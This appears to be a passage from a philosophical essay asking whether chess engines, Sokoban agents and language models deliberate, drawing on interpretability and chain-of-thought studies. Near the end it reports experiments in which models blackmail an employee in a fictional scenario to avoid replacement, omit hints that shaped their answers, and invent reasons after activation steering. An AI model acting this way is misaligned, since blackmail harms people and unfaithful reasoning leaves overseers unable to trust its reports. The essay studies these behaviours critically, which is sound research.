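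1. The program selects a move, then a reply, then a further move, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and supplies priors for the moves available there.
3. The program uses the value to update the average for every move along the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves, and adds one to each move's visit count.

After hundreds of simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the network's outputs control the breadth and depth of the search. Low priors keep the program from spending much time on unpromising moves, and value estimates let it judge positions without playing every line to the end.

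In the first step, the program selects the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, n is the number of times the program has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has seldom tried. Suppose that c is 1, that the program has run 16 simulations from a position with three legal moves, and that an unvisited move has a Q of zero:

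| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0.6 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Pawn move | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Queen sacrifice | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The sacrifice has the lowest prior, but the program selects it because no simulation has tried it. If the network values the resulting position at 0.9, the sacrifice's score rises to about 1.11, and the next simulation explores it further. If the value is −0.8, the score falls to about −0.59, and the next simulation follows the rook move instead.

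AlphaZero's lookahead can therefore be inspected. Anyone can print out the tree and see which continuation led the program to rank one move above another. The formula also illustrates Arpaly and Schroeder's point that deliberation has to rest on steps that are not themselves the result of deliberation. AlphaZero picks the next line to examine by calculating scores and taking the highest, without a further search.

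### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, then estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The researchers then trained networks to reproduce these estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

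The strongest version of the program runs its network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest estimate. Another version names a move directly after one pass. In tests with small networks, this version solved 66 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83 per cent for the version that scores each move. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the larger number of training examples for scoring moves. Neither version simulates the opponent's replies. Like the Q-learner, the stronger version chooses by comparing one number per action, but it learned to produce those numbers by imitating another program's search rather than from reward.

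The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299. To explain the difference, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In the team's own tournament, the network also finished well below the versions of AlphaZero and Stockfish that used search.

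Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed networks to play well rather than to imitate an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks play better than their own networks of similar size and need less computation.

The program that played on Lichess also used two additions to the network. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a separate check for this. In winning positions, the network rates many moves as almost certain to win. It might start on a forced checkmate in five moves and then switch to a different line on the next move, because it has no record of its earlier moves. In such positions, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves.

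This second problem shows the difference between selecting a move and committing to a plan. The network selects a good move but keeps no state to guide the next one. A person who has found a forced checkmate normally carries it through without reconsidering the whole position before each move.

### A table with a move for every position

Suppose somebody ran AlphaZero's search on every possible chess position and recorded the move it chose. A program that looked up each position in this table would play exactly as AlphaZero does. Nobody could build the table, because the number of legal positions is estimated to be above 10⁴⁰. But if such a program could exist, an observer could learn nothing from its play about how it chose its moves.

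Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a similar argument about conversation, directed against the idea behind the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that programmers have listed every possible conversation of a fixed length in which one party's replies are all sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would do as well in the test as an intelligent person, but Block argues that it has no intelligence, because the programmers worked out every reply. If he is right, intelligence depends on how replies are produced as well as on whether they are sensible, a view he calls psychologism. This view allows intelligent beings to process information in different ways,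 but it excludes some ways of producing the right behaviour.

The objection that the machine could not be built is weak, because the view Block attacks is about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were just the ability to give sensible replies, a machine with that ability would be intelligent even if nobody could build it, much as an impossibly large triangle would still have three sides.

Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man reciting romantic poetry that somebody is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but a listener who heard only the poetry could not tell that the man was repeating it. The listener would have to know where the words came from to see what is wrong with the performance, and accepting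 this seems to concede much of what Block wanted.

Block also hoped to rule out a defence used by some functionalists, who had argued that inner differences are irrelevant to intelligence if they make no difference to actual or possible behaviour. Functionalists in Putnam's sense do not need this defence, because they count inner states as well as behaviour. They can say that AlphaZero and the table both select moves, but that only AlphaZero looks ahead when selecting them. Somebody had to look ahead to compile the table, but looking up a move does not repeat that work.

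The network Ruoss and colleagues trained must have learned something more general than a compressed version of such a table. It had about 57 training estimates for each of its parameters, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles started from a position in its training data. It could have learned a large collection of rules of thumb, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or some form of look-ahead spread over its successive layers of computation.

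Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks that had the same number of parameters but different depths, because more layers might allow more steps of look-ahead. Networks with 16 layers solved 81 per cent of the puzzles and those with two layers solved 55 per cent, but those with four solved only 41 per cent, and those with 32 did no better than those with 16. These results don't show whether the networks look ahead, and researchers would have to examine what happens inside them to find out.

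### Looking for future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied one of Leela's networks with the external search switched off. The network has 15 layers. As it runs, it computes a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the board's 64 squares, so the researchers could investigate what information it holds about each square.

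The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb. Starting from about 900,000 puzzles, they discarded those that a much weaker network could solve and kept those that Leela solved, which left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where it can be captured, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. Leela has to output only the first. If it chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, information about the rook move should be somewhere in the network.

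To look for this information, the team trained a probe, a small program that learns to predict a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's destination, the probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe trained the same way on a copy of Leela with random connection strengths was only 15 per cent accurate. Training had therefore put information about the third move into Leela's activations, and the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

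A network can carry information that it does not use. An analyst could use an umbrella shop's sales records to work out which days were wet, but the till does not use the weather to add up a bill. Information about the third move might similarly be a by-product of other calculations and have no effect on the choice of the first move. A probe reveals what an outside observer can extract from a network, so even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the information affects the output.

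Researchers can test for such a difference by changing the activations directly, as Jenner and colleagues did with a technique called activation patching. They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that barely affected the weaker network, since these were likely to matter only to a system that looked further ahead. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered puzzle.

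When they did this in layer 10 to the third move's destination, the odds that Leela gave to the correct first move fell, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square they had not expected to matter. The average of these effects would reduce 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that one connection did at least enough damage to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

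Interfering with other squares and connections did less harm to Leela's play, which is fairly good evidence that the results don't just reflect the damage any interference might do. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. Most of these involved a sacrifice, and the effects were generally weaker in those that didn't. The researchers also traced only a single line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives.

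Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though they grew weaker with distance. He also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave almost equal probability. Disrupting information about the *third* move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the *first* move of the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two lines by their consequences.

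Probes also found the opponent's replies in Leela's activations, but patching did not conclusively show that these representations affect its choice of move. Cruz acknowledges that Leela may be matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning. Some of the components he studied respond to particular arrangements of moves, and a component that is important in positions leading to checkmate may matter much less in others. The experiments are good evidence that information about future moves influences Leela's choice, but Leela may use that information through many specialised mechanisms rather than a general procedure.

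### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

The clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards. Researchers call the agent model-free because nobody built a model of the game into it, though it may still have learned one.

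Earlier experiments had shown that agents of this type play better when given extra time to compute before their first move. The improvement might come from planning or from learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers first used probes to make predictions from the agent's internal state. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes were too simple to compute much on their own, and they did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When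 the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

To test whether these routes affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They then changed its activations so that the squares on the short route represented "never" and the start of the long route represented the appropriate direction. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers, with rates for random changes of similar size in brackets:

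| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

These interventions are more informative than ones that only make a network play worse, because the researchers predicted a particular alternative course of action and the agent carried it out from beginning to end. Damage alone would rarely lead an agent to solve a level by the exact route the researchers had chosen. But random changes sometimes had the desired effect too, so it is important to compare the interventions with them.

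The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, since it came mainly from examples in which a better route replaced an earlier one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified part of the missing mechanism in another trained network of the same type. They found groups of activations that each represent movement in one direction. Connections between these activations extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps. The network thus rejects a route because of where it leads, which allows an alternative to develop.

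Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what these activations had kept from earlier steps, which reduced the proportion of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the remaining activations reduced it by 10.5 per cent. They found similar structures in four other networks. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), reported that such an agent learns to "pace", using up moves while its plan improves.

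There is therefore a good case that the Sokoban agent commits to a plan as well as selecting one. It compares routes and arrives at a state that guides many later moves. For example, if two boxes must pass through the same square at different times, the network can store the second box's direction until the first has gone. The agent may still be comparing routes and revising its plan after it starts to act, but a walker can also settle on a path and keep considering alternatives.

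### When Leela finds the winning move and plays another

A network can look ahead successfully and still not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would have played if its computation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using almost the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, but did not require that Leela solve the puzzle.

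When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions, they found much the same evidence of look-ahead. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. Disrupting information about that move still lowered the probability Leela gave to the winning first move, even though Leela was not going to play that first move. In one puzzle, cutting the connection that carries information back from the third move reduced the probability of the correct first move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Intervention can therefore show that look-ahead influences the output without showing that it determines which move the network chooses.

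In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they altered the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set, the same change led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously got wrong and to miss 129 it had previously solved. Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so the change did more than uncover answers the network had already found. The results still support the suspicion about the last layers, because random alterations helped much less.

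The preference for safety seems more like the driver's habit of turning towards her old office than a judgement that the sacrifice might fail. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own estimate of who would win was more favourable after the winning move than after the one it chose. The preference probably helped Leela in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes.

### Deliberation without a visible step

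The Leela and Sokoban networks both learned to represent future moves and use them in choosing, although nobody wrote a procedure for doing so into either one. If learned connection strengths can realise look-ahead, the lack of a search procedure in a program's code does not show that the program isn't deliberating.

Nor does it show that deliberation is present. Jenner and colleagues note that the network Ruoss and colleagues trained resembles Leela's in architecture and strength, so it may look ahead internally too. But two networks can play equally well for different reasons, as the lookup table illustrates. To find out, researchers would have to intervene similarly on Ruoss and colleagues' network.

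Look-ahead is also a better example of multiple realisability than the accumulation of evidence in brains and swarms. AlphaZero follows one simulated line at a time and counts how often it has tried each move. The Sokoban network extends many parts of a route at once, from both ends. These are different ways of finding out where actions lead, and the differences help to explain how each system makes a good choice. This is close to what Polger and Shapiro require for multiple realisation.

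It is less certain whether such look-ahead is deliberation in Shepherd's sense. The networks represent situations that have not yet arisen, and a goal shapes the process. The Sokoban network can also combine familiar steps into long new routes. It had trained only on small boards, but it solved a board sixteen times as large after Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend its plans. Yet it can combine only the kinds of movement that Sokoban allows, and it does so in response to a board that somebody has given it, so this is at most deliberation within a very narrow subject.

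A system's ability to look ahead also does not determine whether it is an agent on Butlin's account. The simple agent at the lever has a goal but does not look ahead. The Sokoban network is an agent because it learned from the results of its own actions. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to match the results of searches by an earlier network, which makes it look more like one of Butlin's mimics, so it may look ahead without having a goal in his sense.

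### Calculation towards a fixed goal

A critic may accept all this evidence and still say that these programs calculate instead of weighing reasons. AlphaZero combines everything it takes into account, such as a lost queen or an exposed king, into one number, the expected result. Its search does not assess whether that result is worth pursuing. On this objection, comparing moves by how well they serve a fixed goal is no more a practical decision than comparing default probabilities with a bank's threshold.

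If the objection excludes all reasoning towards a fixed goal, it wrongly excludes some human decisions. Aristotle observed that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. A grandmaster in a tournament takes for granted that she wants to win. When she sacrifices her queen because it leads to checkmate, the checkmate is her reason, and she has made a practical decision even if she never questions her goal during the game.

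A human chess player can question the goal of winning. Suppose she is playing her young daughter and sees a forced checkmate. She may notice that the girl is close to tears and decide to play a weaker move. Her daughter's distress is a reason against the checkmate, although it has no bearing on who is winning. AlphaZero cannot represent this kind of consideration, and more simulations would not help, since they would only give it more information about how to win.

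A programmer could change AlphaZero's goal by changing how it scores finished games. If a tournament counted stalemate as a win for the side that forced it, she could score stalemates that way, and the search would immediately begin to favour any forced stalemate it found. Leela's network, used without search, would need retraining, because its preference for ordinary wins is built into the same connection strengths that let it look ahead. The search therefore separates the goal from the means of reaching it more cleanly than the network does. But in both cases somebody else changes the goal, and the program has no reason for the change.

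To establish that a machine with look-ahead makes practical decisions, a functionalist must therefore describe a further role and show that something in the machine fills it. There is a good case that AlphaZero meets Butlin's less demanding standard for acting for reasons, since it plays the sacrifice because its search has found that the sacrifice wins. If acting for reasons also requires the ability to reconsider one's goals, the functionalist has to find states that can count against a goal as well as against a move. The grandmaster was in such a state when she saw that her daughter was close to tears, but a more accurate estimate of who will win does not qualify.

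## Language models that write out reasoning before they answer

AlphaZero cannot represent a child's distress as a reason to lose a game of chess, but a language model can write a paragraph about that reason. Given a suitable question, it will list reasons on both sides, change direction halfway and end with a recommendation. The text looks like practical deliberation, but to establish that it plays that role, one has to show that the model's choice depends on it.

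### How written reasoning can affect an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

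Suppose somebody has an 11.00 meeting an hour and a half away by train, and asks such a model whether to catch the 9.00 or the 9.40. The model writes that the later train arrives at 11.10. That sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of the model's output, so it can make "9.00" a more probable answer. If the model had miscalculated and written 10.50, it might have recommended the later train.

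The model computes activations for each token of the question, and its later steps can draw on these as well as on the written reasoning. The activations might already make the 9.00 train the more likely answer before the model writes any reasoning.

If a model's written reasoning causes its choice, changing the text should change the answer, and the answer should not be predictable from activations that precede the text. If the model chooses first and the text merely follows, the answer should be predictable from those activations, and changing the text should make no difference. If the earlier computation and the text both contribute, predictions from those activations should do better than chance, but changing the text could still change the answer. Which case applies may vary from question to question, even for the same model.

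### A rhyme planned before the line

A model can prepare a choice without writing anything about it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They approximated its network with a more interpretable one made of "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They used this to form hypotheses about how the model arrives at a word, then tested them by changing activations in the original model.

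Researchers prompted a model to write a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became a line about a green meadow. When the researchers intervened at different points in the couplet, only interventions at the line break had an effect.

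The planned word does more than a bare selection would, because it guides the whole line. It is a fairly good candidate for a commitment, though the only sign that the model weighs "rabbit" against "habit" is that features for both are active. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their methods gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet is therefore evidence that the model can plan this way, but it doesn't show how the model usually writes.

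### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for similar preparation in answers to questions. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families two-option tasks, such as judging whether a sentence contains an anachronism. These are not reasoning models, but the prompts included examples of step-by-step reasoning for them to follow. The team trained probes, like those that read future moves from Leela's activations, to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

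| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The early prediction is weakest on the tasks where reasoning helps most. The model apparently works out part of the answer to logic problems as it writes, but has little left to work out on questions about anachronisms.

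Cox and colleagues then altered the models' written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which reasoning had helped least. An answer can therefore be available before the reasoning is written and still change in response to it.

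In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, chose between calling a tool, such as a search function, and replying without one. A probe predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on two sets of requests. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. Some of this success may not have depended on detecting a decision, because requests in one set could come with no tools, and a probe could predict the outcome by detecting their absence.

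The team also calculated the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as it worked. At the greatest strength they tried, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the change. Adding a difference taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play the song. After the intervention, it reasoned that the user must want the volume at 100 and called the tool. Two other language models classified the altered reasoning. On one set of requests, they agreed about 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool, and judged that it had invented supporting facts or intentions in 53 of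 them. The invented reasons resemble those that people gave for choosing faces they had not chosen.

The interventions cannot establish that these choices were fixed before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept altering the activations while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues, in a similar experiment, altered them only after the prompt had ended. The changes could therefore have altered the reasoning, which could then have altered the choice. A better test would alter the activations only once, before the first word.

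Some choices also form late. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies systems that can abstain from acting, reports results from probes at four points in the reasoning. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through its first three quarters, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

### When the answer settles

The difficulty of the question accounts for some of this variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished reasoning. They used a probe, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had a separate language model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

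On relatively easy questions that mostly required recall, the first two methods predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer accurately from early on, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved together. The average gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on hard questions was less closely tied to its progress towards an answer than DeepSeek-R1's was.

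Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and made them answer. They kept only the cases in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence in its final answer, which excluded questions it could answer at once. Often a single sentence took the model from no firm guess to its final answer. This happened after 13 to 23 per cent of the text for gemma-4-26B, depending on the type of problem, and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The text after that sentence was often full of hedging and checking but barely changed the answer's probability.

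Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect. But a check that finds no mistakes also leaves an answer unchanged, and it still matters if it would have corrected a mistake. Their other experiment is more informative because it introduced mistakes. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics by up to five. When they corrupted a fifth of the numbers before the turning point and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they corrupted a fifth of the numbers after the turning point and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95 per cent. With half the numbers corrupted, the figures fell to 27 and 72 per cent. The later text therefore usually has little influence, but corrupting enough of it can change the answer.

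A settled answer to a question in mathematics or science is like the surgeon's diagnosis, because it is about what is true. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied choices about what to do. Their agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They made it choose a direction immediately at many points in its reasoning before each move. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred direction stays the same until the reasoning ends.

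The agent reached this point about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The pattern was nearly the same when the team considered only the reasoning before the agent first named a move as its choice, so the agent was not just repeating a choice it had already stated. Where the team could identify a written commitment, the preference had nearly always settled before it, typically by 523 tokens.

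This is weaker than commitment as a functional role. Someone who is still comparing two flats can say which she would choose if she had to choose now, and may give the same answer all week, without having decided. Okcu and colleagues can also identify the point of commitment only in retrospect, by checking that the preference never changed again. A preference may last because nothing disturbed it, even if the agent has not finished weighing its options. The agent also received no record of its previous moves, so whatever it settled on guided one step and was then lost. The Sokoban agent, which could store a box's direction for later, is a better example of commitment, although it writes no reasoning.

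Another difficulty is that a probe may detect the answer a model is about to mention rather than one it has decided on. A detective about to say "It could be the butler" has the butler in mind, but she may be about to rule him out. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name the model was about to write 97 per cent of the time, but a probe trained to identify the final answer was right only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. The final answer became easy to read from the activations when the model was about to write it.

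A probe may therefore detect the next name instead of a decision. Han and colleagues also found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, where probes could read final answers to general-knowledge questions much more easily than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe together, so they cannot tell what caused the difference. Forced answers avoid this problem because they show what the model would do if it had to stop. This makes the results from Okcu and colleagues more reliable than a probe's, even if they are clearer evidence of a preference than of a decision.

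### Reasons the text leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reasoning a language model writes out often omits considerations that affect its answer. When they added misleading cues to questions, models changed their answers but gave explanations that never mentioned the cues. One might expect the written reasoning to mention such cues if it contributed to the choice.

Yanda Chen and colleagues extended this method to reasoning models in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 openly available reasoning models. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent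 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. But some of the difference may arise simply because final answers leave out most of the reasoning.

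Hint tests measure whether a model's written reasoning fully explains its choice, not whether the reasoning influences that choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the two issues. They collected 40 cases in which a hint had led DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B to a wrong answer without appearing in its reasoning. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model successively longer openings of the original reasoning, and had it complete each one 100 times.

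The more of the reasoning text the researchers supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though its input no longer mentioned the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had received a hint. The reasoning passed on the hint's influence without mentioning it. In a similar experiment, Okcu and colleagues gave their agent reasoning from a different decision, and its move followed that reasoning. Editing the agent's activations directly gave them much less control over its move.

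Conversely, a model can write down a reason that has little effect on what it does. Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an employee. In some of the reasoning, the model wrote that its survival came first. When the researchers repeatedly regenerated the text until neither these sentences nor anything similar appeared, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, which suggests that the stated motive had little influence. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

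The same team found that sentences they wrote and inserted into the reasoning had less effect than sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated. The model often ignored or quickly overrode the team's sentences. If an experimenter edits the text and sees no change, that is therefore only weak evidence that the text has no influence.

In a practical decision, the considerations that favour an option must move the system towards it. It is not enough for the text to contain reasons or affect the choice. In the blackmail scenario, the stated concern for survival is probably not the reason for the choice. The fire officer who credited a "sixth sense" also misdescribed what had moved him, but he still seems to have responded to the heat and the quiet. It is possible to have a reason and misreport it, but the evidence for the reason must then come from something other than the report.

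### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Reports can be more accurate when the choice has a simple structure. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and then asked about them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. "Macbeth", for example, was buying a flat. Five attributes mattered to each character, and the researchers drew a weight for each at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher weighted total:

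score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ describe the option on a common scale. With just two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height gets 72 − 20 = 52. One that scores 0.4 for light and 0.1 for height gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he chooses the first.

The team trained both models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated which weights best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, and common sense would not have helped, since a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

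The correlation between the reported weights and those that explained the choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For versions of the models without the new preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports about half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also report that this training improved the models' descriptions of preferences they already had.

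Like the bank's refusals, these choices depend systematically on features of the options, but the models can also describe some of what the choices depend on. The researchers take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on the choices might have changed both a character's choices and the models' descriptions of that character, without one drawing on the other. Even a perfect report would not meet Dung's standard for acting on reasons, because reporting that low ceilings count in a flat's favour is different from asking whether they should.

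A model that reports its weights accurately may still misdescribe its method. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which is a different skill from adding.

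### Whether the choice is stable

A practical decision should change when the reasons for it change, and stay the same when only irrelevant details, such as wording, change. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a simple case well. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it gave the equivalent word in each language, largely using features that were active in all three. But there is hardly any reason to give another answer, so the example is little evidence of how the model chooses between options that each have reasons in their favour.

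The order of the options is another irrelevant feature. Cox and colleagues randomised which answer they labelled A and which B, and had their probes predict the answer's meaning instead of its letter. The probes' high scores suggest that the early activations reflect an option's meaning rather than its position. Testing whether a model keeps its choice when the order changes would require asking it the same question in both orders and comparing the answers.

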